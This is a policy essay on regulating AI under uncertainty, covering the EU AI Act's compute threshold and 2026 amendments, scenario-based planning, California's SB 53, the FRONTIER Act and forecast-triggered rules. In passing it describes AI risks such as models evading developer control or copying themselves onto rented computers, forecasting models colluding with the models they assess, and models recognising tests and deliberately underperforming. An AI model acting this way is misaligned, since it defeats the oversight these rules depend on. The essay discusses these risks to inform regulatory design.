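The decay also matters less if the threshold is only a first filter. In the EU, if a model crosses the threshold but doesn't warrant the stricter duties, its provider has to do some extra testing and argue its case to the Commission, but the model isn't banned. The Commission can also designate a model that warrants those duties but falls below the threshold. According to Uuk, the Commission has recruited a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert it to such models, and its AI Office has more than 125 staff. This safeguard works while there are a few dozen capable developers to watch, but it becomes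 much weaker if thousands of groups can afford to train a comparable model. Lowering the threshold would bring those groups under the law, but the law would then no longer spare small developers.

Companies may also design around a technical rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered by recombinant DNA, a way of inserting chosen genes. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and produced commercially useful crops that avoided the rules but may pose equal or greater risks. The comparison is imperfect because breeders had been using radiation for decades before the law existed. Still, it shows how a rule about method can steer an industry towards a different method with the same result, and distillation could be that method for AI.

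Wang and colleagues would allow technical thresholds as a last resort, under three conditions. First, rules about uses must be impractical for the risk in question. Second, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself. Third, the benefits of the threshold must outweigh its harms. A compute threshold aimed at biological weapons arguably meets the first two conditions, but the third becomes harder to meet every year as the threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. A compute threshold aimed at discrimination in hiring fails the first condition, because a rule about hiring works well.

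### The 2026 amendments and the missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was the first large test of whether the finished Act could adapt. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The final text is dated 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. The process took eight months, which is fast by EU standards.

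The main reason for the hurry was that Europe was not ready to apply its own rules. The high-risk requirements are general, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and companies rely on technical standards to work out what they mean in practice. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but according to the European Parliament timeline, the only one ready by October 2026 was on quality management. Many national authorities were also late in setting up supervision.

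The amended timetable now runs as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
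| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

The chapter that legislators added late took effect more than two years before the high-risk rules at the centre of the original proposal, partly because it did not have to wait for official standards, which the Commission has not requested for general-purpose models. Providers can instead follow a code of practice, drafted with the help of nearly a thousand participants and published in July 2025. More than twenty companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. The code is voluntary and gives no presumption of compliance, but the Commission can enforce the legal duties it covers with fines of up to 3% of a company's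 worldwide turnover.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus changed little of substance. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and objects that the EU postponed those demands without rethinking them. A critic worried about future models could make a similar complaint from the other side, since the recitals explaining the Omnibus's changes mention no revision of the 10²⁵ line. Three years after the negotiators agreed on that line, a threefold yearly gain would already have made it 27 times too high for the ability it first represented.

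The delay also exempts more systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit sold before that date also exempts later units of the same model. This suits a machine that stays the same for ten years, but if a provider updates its AI every few months, the exemption could be short or very long, depending on which updates count as significant.

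The new bans are better evidence of adaptation. The European Union attributes them to developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. They also depart from the 2021 approach of regulating a system by its intended purpose. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for making such images, or if any user could foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Describing the product as a general image editor does not exempt the provider. Elsewhere the Omnibus still relies on intent, since an AI component in a product now has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

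The bans still took effect only on 2 December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, when the abuse they prohibit was already common. A legislature can catch up this way when a harm is visible and affects people one at a time, but the same delay would be much more dangerous for a harm that arrives all at once.

### Whether neutral wording made the Act last longer

The drafters had tried to avoid such problems by making the Act technology-neutral, so that it would regulate uses and effects without naming a particular technique. The Commission wrote in 2021 that it wanted a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The definition in the final Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This is broad enough to include chatbots and probably whatever replaces them.

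Pagallo distinguishes three kinds of technological neutrality. A law can apply identically whatever the technology, as data protection law does. It can concern one technology without favouring any way of building it, as rules on electronic signatures do. Or it can require a particular feature, provided that any product without it could be modified to comply. The AI Act can't be neutral in the first sense, because it is a law about AI, so the argument has mostly been about the second.

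In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy cited neutrality in opposing stricter duties for the largest general-purpose models. They said the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology as such, and industry groups agreed. Wang and colleagues object to rules for models on more practical grounds. They argue that a model's uses have so little in common that a rule covering all of them can address only shared technical features, such as size, which are weak indicators of any particular harm. They call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance, and would rather regulate uses such as hiring, lending or medical advice directly.

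A qualitative study of nine policy documents from the Act's drafting, including the final text, was more favourable to the specific rules. It examined whether neutrality had helped the Act cover new kinds of AI, anticipate risks and remain enforceable. The broad definition of AI helped with coverage. The chapter on general-purpose models, which critics had called a breach of neutrality, also helped, because without it the Act would have been badly out of date when it was published.

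The study also found that neutral wording had drawbacks. The general requirements leave the details to standards bodies, where industry has strong influence and the public has very little. Providers of high-risk systems must manage "reasonably foreseeable" risks, a requirement that may not cover the unexpected abilities that make general-purpose models hard to regulate. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only in areas the list already covers.

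The study examined the documents' contents and their authors' arguments, but it could not observe how the Act performs because most of it did not yet apply. It also measures durability largely by whether the law covers more kinds of AI. A law can cover a system without making it safer, so Wang and colleagues could accept the finding and still consider the chapter shallow.

The finding also supports some parts of the chapter more than others. The Act defines a general-purpose model mainly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition brought the missing systems under the law, and it would still fit a model built in a way nobody has thought of yet. The 10²⁵ threshold, which determines which of those models get the closest scrutiny, depends instead on how much computing power a dangerous ability required in 2023.

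## Choosing a policy that holds up in several futures

The negotiators who set the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in 2023 could not know which of the Act's assumptions would fail first, and lawmakers writing rules today have the same problem. They can still compare how each policy would do in several different futures. Analysts have developed methods for this in defence, water management and climate policy, where they often face deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses that term for situations where analysts do not know, or the people deciding cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible outcomes are, or how desirable each would be.

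AI policy has all three problems. Researchers disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research, and their forecasts are decades apart. People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about how much medical progress to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe.

### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

Lempert and colleagues, who were working at RAND, call their method robust decision making. A robust policy does acceptably well across many futures, whether or not it is the best in any one of them. The method has four steps:

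1. Analysts list the available policies, the uncertain factors that the decision-makers don't control, the ways these might interact, and the measures that different groups would use to judge the results.
2. A computer calculates how each policy does in a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. The analysts choose a promising policy and search for futures in which it does badly.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those failures, then test it again.

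The analysts eventually stop revising the policy, usually while it still fails in some futures. They describe these failures to the decision-makers, who then know which futures they are counting on not to happen.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They found that no fixed strategy was robust, whether it meant carrying on as before or a crash programme of environmental protection. The best policy they found set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted its measures every year to reach them, unless the cost became too high. It did well across a wide range of futures and under four ways of valuing the results. The team then asked RAND experts to imagine surprises and tested the policy against those.

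Lempert and colleagues offered this as a demonstration on a simple computer model, not as environmental advice. Nobody has even a comparable model of how AI rules affect AI's harms and benefits, so the results of a million computer runs would mostly be guesses. For AI, looking for ways a policy could fail is more useful than the computing, and officials can do it on paper with a handful of futures.

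### Deciding in advance when to switch

The best policy in the RAND demonstration was one that changed over time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) develops a way to plan such changes and illustrates it with water management in the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands.

Planners first set a minimum standard, such as a level of flood safety. They then estimate when each policy would stop meeting that standard in each future, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the policy's sell-by date. Next, they draw a map, like a metro map, of the policies that could replace it at that point. In one illustration, the current policy fails after four years. Two of its possible replacements last the full century in every future, one lasts about five years, and one lasts the century in all but one future. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each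 route.

The planners use the map to choose what to do now, including any preparations that keep later options open. They also choose signposts, which are measurements to watch, and triggers, which are the values at which they will act. When a measurement reaches its trigger, officials responsible for an AI law might keep the law but hire more inspectors, tighten a threshold, or relax a rule that has proved unnecessary. They might also reconsider the whole law.

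Suppose a law requires a person to approve each piece of work that an AI agent completes, and that this works until agents can do six months' work, or 1,000 hours, in one go. METR's latest time horizon is 27 hours. The rule would stop working in mid-2028 if that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in late 2029 if it doubles every seven months. This range is precise enough for Haasnoot and colleagues, who want planners to get the timing only roughly right.

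There is little evidence yet that such plans produce better results. Haasnoot and colleagues describe their Rhine study as a first source of evidence and point out that watching one plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works unless there is a competing plan to compare it with.

### A worked example with three policies and four futures

Lempert and colleagues compare policies by their regret, the shortfall that the minimax regret rule uses:

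regret = best score in that future − this policy's score

The table applies this to three AI policies, using invented scores from 0 to 100. Each score combines the harm a policy prevents, the benefits it preserves and the money it costs. The regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Rapid acceleration | New kind of system | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules fitted to current models | 90 (0) | 60 (15) | 10 (50) | 5 (40) | 50 |
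| Strict limits now | 50 (40) | 55 (20) | 60 (0) | 30 (15) | 40 |
| Light rules with triggers | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 35 (25) | 45 (0) | 25 |

Rules fitted to current models do best if AI stops improving. Strict limits do best if progress accelerates but give up many benefits if it plateaus. Light rules with triggers do fairly well in most futures, though officials may react too slowly in a fast one. They are the minimax-regret choice, with a maximum regret of 25.

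That result depends heavily on how light rules score in a rapid acceleration. If officials respond so slowly that the score is 15 instead of 35, the greatest regret for light rules rises to 45, and strict limits become the minimax choice because their greatest regret is 40. The choice changes once the score for light rules falls below 20, so a government considering them should first find out how quickly it could act on a trigger.

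Adding a policy that would not itself be chosen can also change the minimax choice. Suppose somebody adds an international halt that scores 85 in a rapid acceleration and 20 in every other future. Its greatest regret is 70, so it is not the minimax choice. But it raises the best score in a rapid acceleration from 60 to 85, which increases the greatest regret of light rules to 50, while that of strict limits stays at 40. Strict limits are now the minimax choice, although none of the original scores has changed. Lempert and colleagues add that people can manipulate the rule by misreporting their views.

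The table is better used to work out what someone would have to believe to choose each policy. Rules fitted to current models score 10 points higher than light rules in a plateau but at least 15 points lower in every other future, so their average score is higher only if the chance of a plateau is above 60%. Strict limits can score higher than light rules on average only if the chance of rapid acceleration is above 37.5%, and they always do if that chance is above about 55%.

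This calculation brings back the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid, but a lawmaker only needs to decide whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Lempert and colleagues also allow probabilities late in an analysis, once only a few uncertainties matter. Well-informed people may still choose differently, because both thresholds for strict limits fall within the 35% to 65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave for AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

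### RAND's advice on AI

In RAND's 2026 study of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to governments. They separate policies that are useful on any timeline, such as training expert staff, from those that make sense only if AI advances quickly or only if it advances slowly. They advise governments to say openly which policies depend on a timeline and to reassess those policies as evidence arrives.

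They also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should change it. Governments should base safety and security measures on what AI has been shown to do, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when planning them. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are measurable, but governments must build the programmes beforehand, since expanding unemployment insurance or retraining can take years of legislation and administration.

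Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their reassessment triggers as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Such thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what a result means when it arrives. A trigger that only starts a review avoids committing a government to the wrong response, but the government can also hold the review and do nothing.

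AI has already improved greatly on one of the suggested signposts, the FrontierMath test. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues described AI as well below expert level on the test, but by September AI had nearly mastered it. That supports their warning that yearly assessments may be too slow.

### Working out what a government must be able to do

A trigger is useful only if the government can respond to it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from defence and emergency planning to identify the abilities a government would need in an AI crisis. They argue that preparing for the most likely crisis can fail badly. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

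Mengesha and colleagues built a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.

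Rating a capability in a scenario involves asking whether it meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Its effectiveness and side effects are also scored from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. For example, it can count the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects, or only those in which it stops the crisis.

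In a pilot with 13 of the 65 capabilities, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, containing deployed models led, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which had a substitute, so a government that had built 11 might still fail.

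These results are very tentative. The research team assigned the ratings itself, rated each capability at most twice, and had to guess how well governments would do things they have never done. The method also doesn't show when to invest in a capability. But two of the recommendations need few enough resources to be worth following on weak evidence. Governments can choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

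### Published sets of AI futures

Officials can test policies against the five ready-made scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The scenarios are built from six uncertainties: AI's capabilities, who has access to them, security, adoption, effects on jobs, and international cooperation. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. The office gives no probabilities, and it leaves out future UK government action so that departments can test their own policies.

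The regret table combines two slow futures, Open Frontier and Slow Burn, in a single plateau column. AI is about equally capable in both, but in Open Frontier the best freely downloadable models nearly match the private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Slow Burn, defenders mostly keep up. A rule that relies on a few companies controlling access might therefore work in Slow Burn but fail in Open Frontier.

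The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, bases the five scenarios in *The future of AI* on whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer dominates. Each scenario has two endings. In one of them, Plateau, developers run short of good data and investors lose interest, until one company gambles on an enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the second, the run succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Somebody removes its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The United States, the EU and China do not ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until after these attacks.

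Leicht (2024) gave a warning similar to the second ending before the recent acceleration. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* argued that a plateau would make politicians complacent while chips kept getting cheaper, so progress could be explosive when it resumed. If so, the score of 90 for rules fitted to current models in a plateau is too high if the plateau ends.

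*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a different purpose. Its story, *Plan A*, follows a policy that the group recommends but whose adoption it does not present as its best guess about the future. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies make their AI research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040.

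The AI Futures Project calls this kind of exercise scenario scrutiny. Supporters of a policy try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and the parts they struggle to write expose weak steps and unpleasant side effects. This can reveal problems that a score in a table would not show, but one successful story does not show that a policy is robust. A government would still need to test the plan in other futures, such as ones where the agreement fails or one side cheats.

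### Whether the choice of scenarios decides the answer

Critics can object that the choice of futures determines the choice of policy. In the regret table, a lawmaker who considers only a plateau will choose rules fitted to current models, because those rules have no regret in that future. Mengesha and colleagues note a similar problem in US national emergency planning, where 12 of the 15 scenarios the government once used involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

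Their method reduces this problem by fixing the questions before choosing the scenarios, so critics can see what the library includes. It doesn't remove the problem, because another team might choose different questions. Refusing to assign probabilities doesn't make the result neutral either. If a rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps, a library with more cyberattacks will favour defences against them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and say their scenarios fit the UK's Take-Off future better than Slow Burn.

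Governments can partly guard against choosing scenarios that favor a policy by asking its opponents to supply some of the scenarios. A policy that holds up in its critics' scenarios is more likely to be robust than one tested only by its supporters. If changing the scenarios reverses the result, officials should report that with their recommendation.

### Futures that nobody has listed

The scores in the "new kind of system" column deserve the least trust, because nobody can say how a policy would do against a system they can't describe.

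Lempert and colleagues accept that any analysis will leave some futures out. They would rather include a few impossible futures than omit one that matters, since analysts can discard the impossible ones later. They also think a set of futures can be useful without containing the one that happens, as long as it includes one close enough to lead to the same policy.

That is a reasonable hope when different causes require the same response. If an AI system copies itself onto rented computers, somebody has to detect it, contact the company that owns the computers and have the legal power to shut them down. Those requirements would be similar for a language model and for another kind of system. But if the new system did not need large computers, this preparation would help little, and the planners might not learn that until the crisis.

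Published scenarios can also become outdated quickly. The Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023 and had replaced it by June 2026. At the lowest capability level in the new set, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. AI has already solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so that lower limit looks too low for mathematics. CFG's Plateau scenario has progress stalling by late 2026, when AI was still improving fast. A plateau could still come later, but planners need to update these sets before using them.

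### When there is no time to adapt

A plan to watch and adapt works only if governments can act before the old policy fails. Suppose the law on human approval in our example takes two years to replace. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, lawmakers have to start when the horizon reaches about 93 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they should have started at about 10 hours, which AI passed in early 2026.

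If the legislature had already approved a replacement that could take effect within three months, officials could wait until the task length reached about 560 hours, even at the faster pace. They would still need a reliable measurement, which would be hard to get for tasks that take people months. For fast-moving dangers, it is therefore safer to prepare the response early and set the trigger well below the level at which the old rule fails.

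Some decisions, such as publishing a dangerous model, cannot be corrected later, so any check has to come first. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice. A promise to review the rules when the evidence is clearer can be a way of doing this, unless it specifies what evidence would count and which official must act on it.

Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time. They advise governments to start immediately on the ones they can finish quickly. Choosing who would be in charge in an AI emergency takes much less time than training a new corps of experts, who would need someone to report to in any case.

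## Legal tools for models that do not yet exist

In an AI emergency, officials can act only if a law already gives them the power. The legislators who write that law can't describe the models it will apply to. They can instead define a danger by its effects, let officials change thresholds, set dates for review or expiry, attach duties to a trigger, or make developers show that a new model is safe. Recent laws, bills and proposals in Europe and the United States include examples of all five tools, and each tool tends to fail in a different way.

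### Defining a danger by its effects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first American law written for the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

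That definition does not depend on how the model works, so it could apply to a system built by a method not yet invented. But SB 53 applies it only to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A smaller model that could do the same damage is outside the law. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

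Definitions by effect fail when harm takes a form the drafters did not list. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the limit. The word "foreseeable" is also a problem, because a developer whose tests missed an ability can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

SB 53 also has much stricter requirements for disclosure than for safety. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Companies can therefore update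 their frameworks as models change, but they can also write weak ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that must publish a framework.

### Where American law stands in December 2026

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. No federal AI statute does so yet. New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. The order, from December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that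 neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override them.

The U.S. House of Representatives is considering the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53 and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that this clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

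In November Trahan called instead for a federal minimum, which would let states keep stricter laws. It is unclear who would decide whether a state law is stricter. The bill's prospects are also uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of the House in January.

The outcome affects future models because state legislatures can respond to a new danger when Congress does not. If Congress barred states from imposing new duties and then failed to update its own law, rules written for the models of 2026 would stay in place. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed an earlier draft from the same two sponsors, but said a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

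### Letting officials change the threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either body can extend by another three. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a quarter in three months, so the procedure is fast enough once the Commission has decided what to do.

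That decision is harder because covering the newest models calls for a higher threshold, while covering a particular dangerous ability calls for a lower one. The Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that falls below the threshold but poses a concrete risk across the EU, but only if the panel hears about it.

American drafters have been more reluctant to delegate. One version of California's bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model, and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both provisions. The final law lets the Department of Technology recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

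The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer at the time of the first review, two years later, could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with about a ninth as many. The under secretary could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold in response.

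The restriction does serve a democratic purpose, because it stops an unelected official from extending the law to small companies without a vote in Congress. But there are other ways to limit officials. The EU gave the Commission its power for five years at a time, and Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any point. A legislature could also set a range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and let officials choose any threshold within it. Elected members would still decide how far the law could reach, and officials could raise or lower the threshold as circumstances changed.

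### Reviews and expiry dates

California's Department of Technology must make recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so it could complete every annual review without having to consider a new kind of danger.

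The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers determine before training begins whether the rules will apply to them. These criteria make it difficult to replace the compute threshold with a measure of ability, since nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it.

Under Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission assesses the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. It must review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. AI can change so much in four years that the annual assessments will probably matter more.

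A review can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. In May 2026, while the Justice Department and the AI company xAI were challenging the law in court, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to EPIC, the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The first version may have required too much of companies, but the timing suggests that legal pressure had at least as much influence as new evidence about AI.

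A legislature could prevent this by allowing reviews only to tighten a rule, but then a useless requirement would be very hard to remove. A better approach would be to require the same published evidence for loosening a rule as for tightening it.

Unlike a review, an expiry date forces a decision, because the law changes if nobody acts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would have overridden certain state laws for three years. If Congress then did nothing, states could regulate again, which is a sensible default for a restriction on lawmaking.

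The same clause would be dangerous in a safety rule, because the protection would lapse if the legislature deadlocked. Whether an expiry date is wise therefore depends mostly on what happens if no one acts by then.

### Duties that start when a trigger is met

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor with access to unredacted records. If new information or an unexpected ability made the auditor's last assessment wrong, the auditor would have seven days to report it. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend its development, release or use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

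Triggers often fail because they come too late. SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a loss of control over the model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act omits this condition for both, so a developer would have to report a stolen model even if no one had yet used it to cause harm.

Companies also write triggers for themselves, and one of Anthropic's shows that a trigger can be based on forecasts. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said on 2 November that it might soon meet that threshold. Eight days later, it said in a second amendment that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging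 Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

On 9 November, Anthropic had said in a report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A duty that depended on expected progress would have started, while one that depended only on the released model would not.

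Looking ahead gives people more time to prepare, and in this case it also meant not having to wait for a measurement that may never be precise. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied too widely for an outside body to say with confidence that the pace had doubled.

But outsiders have even less chance of checking an expectation. Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided when it was met and can revise the policy. California law could make such a promise more binding. If a large developer includes a trigger in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state can fine it for ignoring that trigger. The developer may still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

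### Using forecasts as the trigger

Abaluck (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, arguing that rules based on demonstrated abilities may come into force after the dangerous change has happened. Under this plan, a government agency or its contractor, rather than the companies, would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each system would separately estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the laboratory carried on as planned.

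If the forecast danger rose above a set level, the regulator would intervene, most naturally by pausing development. Work could resume once the forecast danger from resuming had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

The questions would be as exact as a betting contract. In one example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The forecasters estimate the chance that, by June 2029, the model will have been a substantial cause of an incident that kills at least a million people.

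Abaluck does not set a trigger level, except to say that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action. The cost rule for precautions gives a rough starting point. A $20 billion pause that would reliably prevent a $2 trillion disaster is worthwhile if the chance of that disaster is above 1%.

At that level, errors would be hard to detect. Suppose laboratories release 20 models a year and forecasters give each a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Even if the forecasters are right and the risks are independent, ten years would pass without a disaster 13% of the time. A quiet decade would therefore be weak evidence that the forecasts were too high.

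The most important forecasts would also be the hardest to score. If a forecast triggers a pause at a laboratory, nobody learns what would have happened without the pause.

Forecasting more often also makes false alarms more likely. If random error pushes a safe laboratory's weekly forecast above the threshold 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41%. Abaluck suggests regulators might combine several risks by taking the highest. With five risks, the chance of a false alarm rises to 93%. Regulators could wait for four high forecasts in a row, but a real warning would then take a month to have any effect.

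Abaluck would test the systems on events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as model releases, benchmark scores and minor security failures. This would expose bad forecasters, but good results would be limited evidence of skill at predicting catastrophes. When Abaluck wrote, the best AI systems still trailed the best human forecasters, so the plan supplemented AI forecasts with human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that AI has probably caught up on the institute's test, though the test does not cover secret research or unprecedented disasters.

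Laboratories would have strong reasons to manipulate or evade the forecasts. Staff could leave worrying results out of their notes, or test draft documents on public AI models to find the wording that produces the lowest forecast. A laboratory could also add a token safeguard so that a forecast about releasing the model without safeguards would no longer apply.

Abaluck proposes audits, heavy civil penalties and criminal liability for concealment, and would keep the choice of forecasting systems secret. Secrecy may not help much, because only a few companies make models good enough for the job, and the system would regulate those same companies. The forecasting models might also collude with the models they assess, and Abaluck accepts that regulators probably can't entirely prevent a model from hiding code.

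These problems are a strong argument against an automatic pause, but a much weaker one against using the forecasts to prioritize laboratories for human inspection, where a false alarm would waste days instead of billions of dollars.

### Making developers state their assumptions

Regulators can also ask developers to explain why they believe a new model is safe. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that developers who rely on safety tests publish the assumptions behind them and defend each one before outside experts. Under their proposal, development should stop if the defence is inadequate.

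Suppose a model fails a set of laboratory-planning questions, and its developer concludes that it can't help with a biological attack. That conclusion rests on at least three assumptions: that the testers thought of every important kind of attack, that a model that fails the questions would also fail at the real task, and that the tests measured the model's full ability. The third assumption is doubtful if the model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

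To support claims about future models, developers often look for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the precursor does appear first, and early enough for a test to detect it.

For example, suppose the dangerous ability takes four times as much effective compute as the precursor. If each year training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and developers close the gap in less than seven months. A developer that tests every six months could have as little as three weeks' warning. Stating the assumption lets a regulator do this calculation and see which safety claims to reopen if progress speeds up.

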